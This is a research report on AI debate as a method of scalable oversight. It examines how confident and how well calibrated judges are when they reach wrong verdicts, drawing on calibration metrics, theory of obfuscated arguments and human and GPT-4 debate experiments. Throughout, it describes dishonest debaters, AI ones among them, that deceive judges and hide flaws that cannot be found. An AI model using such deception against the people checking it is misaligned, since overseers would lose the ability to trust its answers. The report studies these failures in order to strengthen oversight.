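# Judge confidence and calibration in AI debates that reach wrong verdicts

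## What a wrong verdict is and how a judge's confidence is measured

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people who check their work. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who could not have settled the question alone reads the exchange and picks a side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI. They worried that human ratings, which are often used to train AI systems, stop being useful once the raters cannot tell a good answer from one that merely looks good.

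The wider problem is called scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) frames it as whether an overseer with limited resources can still evaluate and steer a more capable system, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) counts debate among the primary approaches to it. But the debater with the wrong answer sometimes wins, and the resulting harm depends partly on how confident the judge was.

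### Debate and consultancy

In the original game, both debaters see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then names a winner. Each debater tries only to win. Irving and colleagues based the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth, because a capable opponent will expose a lie.

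Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge might have felt certain of Bali after the opening answers and equally certain of Alaska after Alice's objection, each time because a relevant fact had not yet come up. Irving and colleagues therefore let the debate run until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels ready to decide sooner. They also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. Where people judge some questions badly, they suggest, it may be enough to know which questions those are.

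Irving and colleagues let the debaters choose their answers, and both may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead. The *honest debater* must argue for the correct answer and the *dishonest debater* for an incorrect one. These labels describe only the assignment, since an honest debater can still misread the evidence or lie. A *wrong verdict* is the judge's final choice of the incorrect answer.

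Researchers measure what the second debater contributes by comparing debate with a baseline called *consultancy*, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The consultant has a 50% chance of arguing for the wrong answer, so the judge starts from even odds, as in a debate. Michael and colleagues also doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could receive as much text per round as from two debaters. They meant consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that rewards a model based on people's ratings of its outputs. If raters cannot tell true from false, this method trains the model to sound truthful.

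Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse can make consultancy artificially weak, so they have the model argue for its own solution instead. Their objection matters when measuring how much better debate is than the alternatives. For studying wrong verdicts, forced sides are useful because they reliably produce dishonest arguments on questions whose correct answers are known. However, they also fix the odds that an answer is wrong at 50/50, and a judge whose confidence is well calibrated to those odds may be poorly calibrated where, say, only one answer in ten is wrong.

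### Stories the judge has not read

When Irving and colleagues wrote, AI systems were mostly weaker than people at the tasks of interest, so nobody could directly test debaters that reason better than their judge. They proposed giving the debaters information that the judge lacks, as a substitute for better reasoning. This design, called *information asymmetry*, works only if the debaters cannot forge what they reveal. For example, a debate over whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody shows the coin.

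Most of the early experiments built the asymmetry from a dataset of reading-comprehension questions. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired writers to read texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and write four-option questions about them. One group of people then answered each question after reading the whole text with no time limit, while another group had 45 seconds to skim or search the text and answer. Of the 6,737 questions in the dataset, 3,360 form a HARD subset, which most of the timed group got wrong. On that subset, the majority answer of three new readers with no time limit was right 89.1% of the time. Debate researchers mostly take HARD questions about old science-fiction stories, keep those that every untimed reader got right, and cut the options to the correct answer and the wrong answer that readers rated the best distractor. The debaters have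 the story. The judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote, with a mark on quotations that match the text. General knowledge helps the judge little because the stories are invented.

This report returns to two protocols that use this material. Michael and colleagues let the judge question the debaters and decide when to stop, with a small penalty for each extra round. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used large language models (LLMs) as debaters and fixed the length at three rounds. In both, the debaters' advantage over the judge is access to a text, but an AI system might also surpass its judge in other ways.

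A verdict is "wrong" here if it differs from the answer marked in the dataset, but the marked answer may itself be wrong. Debaters in the study by Michael and colleagues rated about a tenth of the marked answers as wholly arguable and another 3% as probably or definitely incorrect. From these ratings, the researchers estimated a ceiling of about 92.5% on judge accuracy, though they allow that the true ceiling may be higher. If the estimate is right, even a flawless reader who always reports 95% confidence would be slightly overconfident, and some high-confidence verdicts are counted as wrong only because the answer key is wrong.

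### Why confidence matters when the verdict is wrong

Khan and colleagues present debate as a way to produce labels for questions beyond the judge's knowledge. People using these labels can discard one that the judge gave with 55% confidence, or send it to a second judge or an expert. But they can't tell a wrong label given with 95% confidence apart from a right one given with the same confidence, so both go into the data.

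Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a set of slides on work in progress, describes debaters trained by reinforcement learning, with the judge's confidence in their answer as the reward. A dishonest debater then receives a small reward for leaving the judge slightly persuaded and a large one for leaving the judge certain. According to Elasky and colleagues, when a judge approves or rejects a model's answer during training, approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In a two-answer debate, a wrong verdict both approves a wrong answer and rejects a right one.

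Bowman's design lets the judge decline to give a confident judgment when neither side has made a compelling case. Michael and colleagues hoped that asking judges for probabilities would let debate "fail gracefully" on questions whose arguments are too complicated to follow. This works only if judges report low confidence when they are wrong.

### Measuring confidence

Human judges in the study by Michael and colleagues divided 100% between the two answers in every round. Khan and colleagues gave human judges a scale from 5% to 95%, so they could not report certainty. For language model judges, Khan and colleagues took the probabilities the model assigned to "A" and "B" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to one. In every case, *confidence* means the probability on the answer the judge chose, which lies between 50% and 100% when there are two answers.

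*Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard definition. Let $\hat Y$ be the chosen answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat P$ the confidence. A judge is perfectly calibrated if, for every level $p$,

$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p.$$

Of the verdicts given at 80%, in other words, 80% are right. No finite set of debates can establish this exactly, so researchers sort the verdicts into $M$ bins by confidence and compare averages. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is

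$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|,$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ verdicts and $\mathrm{acc}_m$ and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ are its accuracy and its mean confidence. Guo and colleagues also define a *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any single bin.

*Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) notes that ECE does not show whether a judge is overconfident or underconfident, which is a serious omission when the judge's wrong verdicts become training data. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) shows by proof and experiment that binning can also hide error. Suppose a judge gives 92% confidence on fifty verdicts, all of them right, and 98% on another fifty, of which 45 are right. In a bin from 90% to 100%, mean confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the gap is zero, even though one in ten of the judge's most confident verdicts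 is wrong. Small samples exaggerate error instead. Ten verdicts at 95% confidence can be 90% or 100% right, but not 95%, so even an ideal judge will show a gap of at least five points.

Scoring rules avoid bins by grading each verdict separately. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome,

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat p_i - o_i)^2,$$

with $o_i = 1$ for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time yields 0.25. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use a form that adds up the squared errors on all the answers and reverses the sign. With two answers that doubles the size of every number, so Brier scores from different papers are comparable only after a check of the formula.

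The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability $p^*_i$ that the judge gave to the correct answer, averaged over verdicts:

$$\mathrm{LS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p^*_i.$$

The log score is never above zero, and higher is better. Michael and colleagues paid their participants by the hour but ranked the judges on this score, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% scores $\log_2 0.5 = -1$. Putting 60% on the wrong answer leaves 40% on the right one and scores $\log_2 0.4 \approx -1.32$, which is only a little worse. Putting 95% on the wrong answer scores $\log_2 0.05 \approx -4.32$. A right verdict at 95% scores about −0.07, so a judge needs four of them to bring the average back above −1 after one wrong verdict at 95%. The Brier score penalizes these errors less, at 0.36 for the error at 60% and about 0.90 for the error at 95%, and it can never exceed 1, whereas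 the log score has no floor as confidence in the wrong answer approaches certainty.

Both rules are *strictly proper*, meaning that a judge gets its best expected score only by reporting what it believes. For the log score, a judge who believes an answer has probability $q$ and reports $p$ expects $q\log_2 p + (1-q)\log_2(1-p)$, which is highest only at $p = q$. Scoring judges by the probability they put on the correct answer would lack this property. A judge leaning even slightly to one side would do best to claim 100%, so the experimenter would record more confidence than the judge had.

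The remaining measures concern what happens when someone acts on the confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, study classifiers that answer "don't know" whenever their confidence falls below a threshold $\theta$. *Coverage* is the share of verdicts that survive the threshold, and *selective accuracy* is the accuracy of the survivors:

$$\mathrm{cov}(\theta) = \frac{\#\{i : \hat p_i \ge \theta\}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(\theta) = \frac{\#\{i : \hat p_i \ge \theta,\ o_i = 1\}}{\#\{i : \hat p_i \ge \theta\}}.$$

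Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidences are informative, raises accuracy. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two usual ways to choose the threshold. The first sets a maximum error rate and keeps as many verdicts as possible. The second sets a minimum share of verdicts to keep and makes the error rate as low as possible. An overseer who can send a fifth of all debates to expert review would use the second and keep the judge's verdicts on the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv observe that for either method the confidences need only rank the verdicts correctly and need not be true probabilities.

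### Three judges with the same accuracy

Three hypothetical judges each decide 100 debates and get 80 right. Judge A always reports 80% confidence. Judge B reports 95% confidence in 60 debates and gets 57 of them right, then reports 57.5% in the other 40 and gets 23 right. Judge C always reports 95%.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
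| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.126 | 0.183 |
| Mean log score (higher is better) | −0.72 | −0.57 | −0.92 |
| Wrong verdicts at 80% confidence or above | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| Wrong verdicts at 95% confidence or above | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Coverage at a 90% threshold | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Selective accuracy at that threshold | none left | 95% | 80% |

Judges A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but they differ in how confident they were when wrong. A made all 20 of its errors at 80% confidence, while B made three at 95% and the other 17 at little better than a coin flip. C made all 20 at 95%. A calibration figure averaged over all verdicts therefore does not measure how confident a judge was in its wrong ones. The term "confident error" also needs a stated confidence level, since A has 20 such errors at 80% and none at 95%.

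An overseer who sends B's 40 unsure verdicts to an expert catches 17 of the 20 errors. A and C each give every verdict the same confidence, so the overseer can't use it to choose which verdicts to send. Guo and colleagues describe ways to rescale a model's confidences after training. Rescaling could turn C into A by replacing each 95% with 80%, but it could not turn C into B. Gneiting and Raftery call the concentration of forecasts *sharpness*, which B has and A lacks, and hold that a forecaster should be as sharp as possible while remaining calibrated. B does best on both scoring rules. However, the Brier score separates A from C by barely 0.02, so it is a poor way to detect a judge that makes 20 errors at 95% confidence. On the log score, C does hardly better than a coin flip, even though 80% of its verdicts are correct.

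Calibration does guarantee something about errors at the top of the scale. If a judge is perfectly calibrated, a verdict given at confidence $p$ is wrong with probability $1-p$. Averaging over all verdicts at or above a level $c$,

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \hat P \ge c) = E\bigl[\,1-\hat P \mid \hat P \ge c\,\bigr] \le 1-c.$$

So at most a fraction $1-c$ of a calibrated judge's verdicts at confidence $c$ or above can be wrong. B is exactly at the limit at 95%, with 3 errors in 60 verdicts. C made 20 errors in 100 where the limit is 5, so it is not calibrated. In a real experiment the limit holds only on average, and a calibrated judge can easily exceed it by chance when there are few verdicts. A perfectly calibrated judge who gives 20 verdicts at 95% will exceed the limit of one error about one time in four.

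The bound limits the share of confident verdicts that are wrong, but all of a calibrated judge's errors could still be confident ones. For example, a judge who says 95% in 100 debates and is right in 95 is calibrated, yet makes all five errors at 95% confidence. The bound also applies only to the mixture of debates on which the judge is calibrated. If 90 of those 100 debates contained no errors, the other ten contained all five, so the judge was right in only half of them despite saying 95%. Those ten could be debates decided by an *obfuscated argument*, one so long or complex that nobody in the debate can locate its flaw. A debater rewarded for winning has an incentive to make such debates more common.

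## What theory says a judge should believe after an argument too complex to check

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued over physics problems before judges who could not solve them. Dishonest debaters could often defend a false answer with an argument whose fatal flaw neither side could find. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but the honest one could say only that each step had a small chance of being false. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases the judge sees one debater vouch for a complicated argument and the other doubt it, and almost any step the judge checks will hold up.

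### A flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. The question is whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a test which shows that it does, and argues that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater can keep splitting each range into smaller ones. A judge who follows the argument down to a single small range will almost certainly find no factor there.

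Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for them, so the failure to name one proves little. Barnes and Christiano could find nothing comparable that would expose the physics arguments. To build such an argument in their method, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, assumes it, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the debater has either reached something true or accumulated enough false assumptions to support the false answer.

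A judge must also have very precise confidence when an argument is split into small steps. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the debaters' largest disagreement over any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask. Small differences matter because the probabilities of the steps multiply. A conclusion that needs thirty independent steps is 74% likely when each step is 99% likely, but only 29% likely when each step is 96% likely.

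### What a Bayesian judge would report

Suppose a judge starts at 50% and then reads an argument in which nobody has exposed a flaw. Let $s$ be the chance that an argument for a true claim gets through unexposed, and $t$ the chance that an argument for a false claim does. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{no flaw exposed}) = \frac{s}{s+t}.$$

If $s = t$, a judge should report 50%, however convincing the argument sounds. A judge who instead believes that 90% of such arguments are sound reports 90% and is right half the time. Its Brier score is 0.41 and its mean log score is −1.74, both worse than the 0.25 and −1 it would get by always reporting 50%.

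Checking a few steps of an argument should raise a judge's confidence only slightly. Suppose a false argument has exactly one flawed step and the judge checks a randomly chosen fraction $f$ of the steps without finding it. A true argument always passes this check and a false one passes with probability $1-f$, so a judge who started at 50% should believe the claim with probability $1/(2-f)$. Checking a tenth of the steps raises confidence to only 53%, and the judge must check 89% of the steps to justify 90% confidence. As Barnes and Christiano point out, anyone who can check that much could skip the debate and have the debaters write out their whole arguments.

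The opposing debater is supposed to solve this by searching for the flaw for the judge. If the opponent would expose nine out of ten false arguments and never discredits a true one, then $t = 0.1$, and a judge who sees no flaw exposed should be 91% confident. If the opponent cannot find flaws of this kind, the judge should be 50% confident. The transcript may be the same in both cases, so the judge also needs to know how good the opponent is at finding flaws to set the right level of confidence.

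### Calibration depends on who is debating

In a hypothetical set of 100 debates, one debater defends a claim and another attacks it, and half the claims are false. The defender's argument survives with no flaw exposed for 45 of the 50 true claims and 5 of the 50 false ones. A judge that reports 90% confidence in these 50 surviving arguments is perfectly calibrated. The defenders then get better at hiding flaws, and 45 false claims survive along with the 45 true ones. Each debate may look no different from before, but a judge that still reports 90% is now wrong in 45 of 90 cases, up from 5 of 50.

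A judge who learned the correct answers would soon notice if their confidence was misplaced. Michael and colleagues showed their judges the answer after every debate for this reason, but they note that this feedback may not be available when debate systems are deployed. They also say that a judge's decision depends on how the judge expects the debaters to behave and how skilled the judge thinks they are. Those expectations need updating when the debaters change. In their study, dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, deceived them only 13% of the time.

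Some evidence does not depend on the debater's habits. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an organizer who tests an AI-written conference schedule by picking one of its $J$ requirements at random and checking it against fixed records. A schedule with a conflict fails this check with probability at least $1/J$, whatever the AI says in its defence. Methods that calibrate a judge on labelled examples lack this guarantee, because their accuracy depends on how well the examples represent later cases. But the guarantee depends on the structure of the task, and for most arguments in ordinary language nobody knows the chance that a given check would expose a flaw.

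### The hope that debate fails gracefully

Michael and colleagues hoped that debate would fail gracefully in stalemates, where both debaters argue as well as they can and the judge still cannot follow. They said this requires judges to be well calibrated, which they found difficult to achieve at high confidence.

This condition has to hold on the stalemates specifically, since good calibration across all debates can hide overconfidence on the obfuscated ones. To avoid this overconfidence, a judge must recognize when an argument is of a kind whose flaws the opponent could not be expected to find. An honest debater may know from experience that an argument is of this kind but have no way to convey it. Barnes and Christiano give the example of an expert who distrusts an approach after seeing many similar problems.

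A judge who stays at 50% after every fragile argument fails gracefully, but also gives no credit to the arguments that are correct. Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check, so such a judge could not reach a conclusion about them. This is much less harmful than a confident error, but it falls short of their aim of being able to learn anything the AI system knows.

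### Making a debater supply the probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which one of the debaters, rather than the judge, expresses doubt. The prover answers the question and breaks the answer into subclaims, and the estimator assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks a subclaim, claims that its probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn. In each round, the prover gains if the estimator's new probabilities contradict the earlier one in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. A human judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities only in the last round.

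Suppose a claim is true only if all ten of its subclaims are true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and still reject the whole claim, because it is certain that one of the ten is false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, on which the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points, and if the prover obfuscates again, the next error is at most one percentage point. The prover's reward is proportional to the error, so it gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw. In the older form of debate, the opponent had to point to the false subclaim to win.

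The guarantees assume that a truthful prover can answer every subclaim it raises and that its argument is *stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of being wrong, where $\rho$ is a fixed, preferably small number. For example, $\rho$ is 4 for the claim that most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do, and 10 for a claim that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected the error. The estimator also needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can contain only a few.

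Stability matters only for accepting true claims. When an argument is unstable, the estimator can defeat an honest prover as well as a dishonest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose this because their protocol cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones. The Bayesian judge makes the same choice by staying at 50%. Their result is also an average over many questions, so it shows that training rewards the prover for answering correctly in most cases but does not guarantee that any one debate ends with the right answer.

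*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by four of the same authors, describes a later protocol whose guarantee holds for every individual question. The opponent can win at once by showing that an argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities set by the protocol. Suppose a debater claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support some conclusion, when most do not. At least a quarter of the papers listed as supporting it must be wrongly listed, so one random check finds an error with probability at least 1/4. If the debater claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single wrong listing could reverse the majority, and the probability of finding it may be as low as 1/50.

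These figures determine how confident a judge can justifiably be. If true claims always pass and the judge starts at 50%, eight random checks that expose no lie justify 91% confidence in the two-thirds case, but only 54% in the case of 50 papers out of 99. Longer debates justify even less confidence, because the opponent has to choose the right branch at every level. With three levels and a 1/4 chance at each, one debate is guaranteed only a 1/64 chance of catching a lie. A judge who sees one such debate expose no flaw should therefore move from 50% to 50.4%, and would need 140 of them to reach 90%. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

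The calculation assumes that people never make a mistake at the last step. Zhang and colleagues allow for such mistakes and show that every extra check gives a true claim another chance to fail. More checking can therefore reduce wrongful confidence but lead people to reject true claims. For example, if a person correctly passes a true claim 99% of the time, and one failed check is enough to reject it, the claim survives 140 independent checks only 24% of the time.

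Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train prover-estimator debate on QuALITY questions, using language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the estimator directly on its Brier score, but its calibration did not reliably improve. In a sample transcript, its probabilities stayed near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the story. The likelier cause is that the model could not do the task, although the theory recommends similar caution for obfuscated arguments. The prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way models learn. But the models were so small and the debates so shallow that lack of ability could also explain the results, and the experiment did not test hidden flaws.

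### Whether a weak judge really falls to chance

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models mathematically what happens as the judge gets weaker. Two expert systems disagree, and one of them is right. In debate, each must keep defending its first answer. In disagreement resolution, the alternative the paper proposes, the experts look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. Jiang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently weak judge does at least as well with disagreement resolution as with debate, provided the experts are well calibrated.

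Jiang and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that a weak judge's accuracy in debate approaches 50%. In their model, a judge with no ability of its own picks between the two answers at random, and accuracy never falls as ability rises. This leaves out judges who are both weak and easily misled.

Their own experiments give reason to doubt it. Two small, older language models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, judged stronger ones on expert-level questions. On one set of graduate-level science questions, both judges scored 22.8% unaided, about what guessing among four options would give. After debates, GPT-4o-mini scored 69.2% and Gemma 46.8%. Part of the improvement could come from favouring the expert that was right more often, but on a sample in which each expert was right about half the time, the scores were still 61.8% and 43.1%. A judge that cannot answer the questions can evidently still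 judge arguments about them better than chance, and its unaided accuracy does not predict how well.

Accuracy also fell well below the supposed floor. In the balanced samples, judges scored under 50% after debate in nine of the twelve combinations of judge, experts and question set. The lowest accuracy was 24.2%, for GPT-4o-mini on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test across many academic subjects. Either the judge often chose an answer that neither debater had proposed, which the theoretical model assumes is rare, or the wrong side was systematically more convincing.

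The condition on the experts fails too. The proof guarantees that both experts end on the right answer with probability at least $1 - 8\beta$, where $\beta$ is the larger of their two Brier scores. Jiang and colleagues converted the experts' stated confidence into numbers, with "high" counting as 75%. Even an expert who always said "high" and was always right would have a Brier score of 0.0625, and with $\beta$ at that value the guaranteed probability is only 50%. The theorem therefore cannot explain why disagreement resolution was more accurate than debate in the experiments (62.1% against 49.2%).

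The model also does not predict confidence, which Jiang and colleagues did not measure for the judges. A judge with 50% accuracy might report 50% or 95% confidence. When there are two answers, a judge cannot report less than 50% confidence in the one it chose, so a judge with accuracy below 50% must be somewhat overconfident. For example, a judge that is right 24% of the time is overconfident by at least 26 percentage points, even if it says it is guessing.

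### Predictions for the experiments

Judges' confidence should fall to chance when they know that false arguments survive their scrutiny as often as true ones. An experimenter can teach them this by keeping the same debaters and telling judges the correct answer after each debate. If the debaters are good at obfuscation, accuracy and average confidence should then fall together towards 50%. Judges would stay well calibrated and would reach few verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

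Theory predicts that judges will stay confident in wrong verdicts when they overestimate the opponent's ability to expose flaws. The clearest test is to let judges learn from weak debaters with the answers shown, then withhold the answers and bring in debaters who hide flaws better. Accuracy should drop while confidence stays the same. The same error can occur without obfuscation if an honest debater misses a flaw it could have found and the judge takes its silence as support for the other side.

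Judges who cannot tell right arguments from wrong ones should also be equally confident in their right and wrong verdicts, whatever their overall level of confidence. Raising the confidence threshold for accepting verdicts should then remove some verdicts without making the rest more accurate. Judges who are less sure when they are wrong must have picked up some clue that the argument was bad. Debates about QuALITY stories should offer such clues fairly often, since a debater who can search the whole story has a good chance of finding the passage that exposes a false claim. Confident errors in these debates would more likely come from a missed passage or misplaced trust in the opponent than from a flaw that nobody could find.

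## Human debaters and human judges on stories the judge has not read

The first two experiments with debates about QuALITY stories found that arguments did not help people choose the right answer. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers in at most 500 characters, with up to three short excerpts as evidence. Then 194 crowdworkers chose between two answers with 90 seconds to look at the story. About half of the questions had a wrong answer that met both of the study's tests for being tempting. On these questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the excerpts added, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments.

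The workers did not rate their confidence, but 21 of the 91 who answered a survey said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them as too misleading. These 21 were no more or less accurate than the others. Workers were also slightly more likely to pick the answer with the longer argument, although arguments for right and wrong answers did not differ significantly in length.

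*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added written rebuttals and measured judges' confidence. The researchers picked the 16 best of 32 judges from a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. Judges answered on a seven-point slider whose middle position meant abstaining. At first, abstaining earned 15 cents and a fully confident answer won or lost 60 cents, so the best strategy was to abstain when less than about 60% sure and to use the ends of the slider only when at least 70% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers expected. In a survey, several said they disliked looking indecisive or thought their job was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. The researchers then changed the payments so that the best strategy was to abstain when less than 75% sure and to claim full confidence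 only when at least 85% sure.

| After the rebuttal round | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive to abstain, excerpts only | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Weak incentive, excerpts and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Strong incentive, excerpts only | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Strong incentive, excerpts and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

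Under the weak incentive, judges who read arguments were more often confidently wrong and less often confidently right than judges who saw only excerpts. Under the strong incentive, judges who read arguments were slightly less often confidently wrong than those who saw only excerpts. Only the incentive had a statistically significant effect, so the apparent harm from arguments may be due to chance.

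Judges who read arguments abstained more under the stronger incentive, which reduced their right answers by 7.5 percentage points and their wrong answers by 7.4. If the questions in the two rounds were equally hard, the answers they gave up were right only about half the time. These judges could tell fairly well which of their answers were guesses, but they withheld them only when the payments made it worthwhile.

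### Longer debates, with no access to the story

Michael and colleagues suspected that the earlier judges had learned so much from skimming the story that they paid little attention to the arguments. They also thought that a debater who will face no further reply has less reason to avoid lying. In their own protocol, the judge could not open the story and could always ask for another round.

Nineteen people both debated and judged: 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student. They took part in 413 sessions between February and August 2023, all with a human judge. Of these, 154 were debates between people and 96 were consultancies with a human consultant. In the other 163, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant.

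Each session began with the judge's opening probabilities, which were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Both debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. After that they took turns, with up to 750 characters each per turn, of which 250 could be quotations. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so together the debaters could quote at most about 1.8% of a story per round. The platform showed the judge both speeches at once, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who they were. The debaters could see the judge's comments and new probabilities after each round.

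Michael and colleagues scored each debater by the logarithm of the final probability the judge assigned to that debater's answer. A debater who raises this probability from 60% to 99% gains 0.7 points, whereas raising it from 1% to 10% gains 3.3. The dishonest debaters therefore had more reason to keep the judge in doubt when they were losing than to make the judge certain when they were winning. Bowman's proposal to reward debaters in proportion to the judge's confidence would give them a stronger incentive to make the judge certain.

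### Accuracy and calibration

Judges were most accurate and best calibrated in debates between people. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| ECE of final verdicts | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
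| Mean number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Mean score, with turn penalty | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |
| Mean log score without the penalty | −0.76 | −1.04 | −1.01 | −0.95 |
| Log score from always reporting the average accuracy | −0.63 | −0.83 | −0.76 | −0.72 |

The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Chance also accounts for some of the calibration error. With verdicts spread evenly over five confidence bins, a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.06 after 154 verdicts and 0.08 after 76, so small samples explain only a little of the difference between 0.11 and 0.17. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) later reported that debate also improved human judges' calibration on claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

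Even verdicts given at 95% confidence or more were right only 88% of the time in human debate, whereas a calibrated judge would be right at least 95% of the time. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this gap. An overseer who kept only the verdicts at this confidence level would have reduced the error rate from 16% to 12%, a small improvement given that it meant discarding all the others. If half of the 154 verdicts were that confident, they included about nine of the 24 wrong ones.

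To get more data for each confidence level, Michael and colleagues also plotted calibration using the probabilities from every turn. Judges were overconfident between 90% and 100% in all four conditions. Below 90%, they tended to be overconfident in human consultancy but underconfident in human debate, where a judge who said 75% tended to be right more than 75% of the time. A weakness of using every turn is that the errors are not independent, since a judge who leans the wrong way for four rounds adds four errors to the plot.

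Even with the correct answer shown after every session, judges would have needed far more practice to notice their overconfidence. Each participant had only about 22 sessions, divided among four conditions. In 20 verdicts, a judge who is right 95% of the time would average one error, and a judge who is right 88% of the time would average two or three.

### What the scores imply

Michael and colleagues point out that, because of the turn penalty, the average judge would have scored better by flipping a coin at the start, for a score of −1, than by judging an AI debate or either kind of consultancy. Even without the penalty, AI debate averages about −1.0, no better than a coin flip, although judges picked the right answer 78% of the time.

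Another of the study's measures is consistent with this calculation. Michael and colleagues measured the change in the judge's probability on the correct answer from start to finish, in bits, and divided it by the number of rounds. Human debate added 0.09 bits per round, and AI debate added 0.00. Over 2.7 rounds, the gain from human debate raises the score from −1 to about −0.76.

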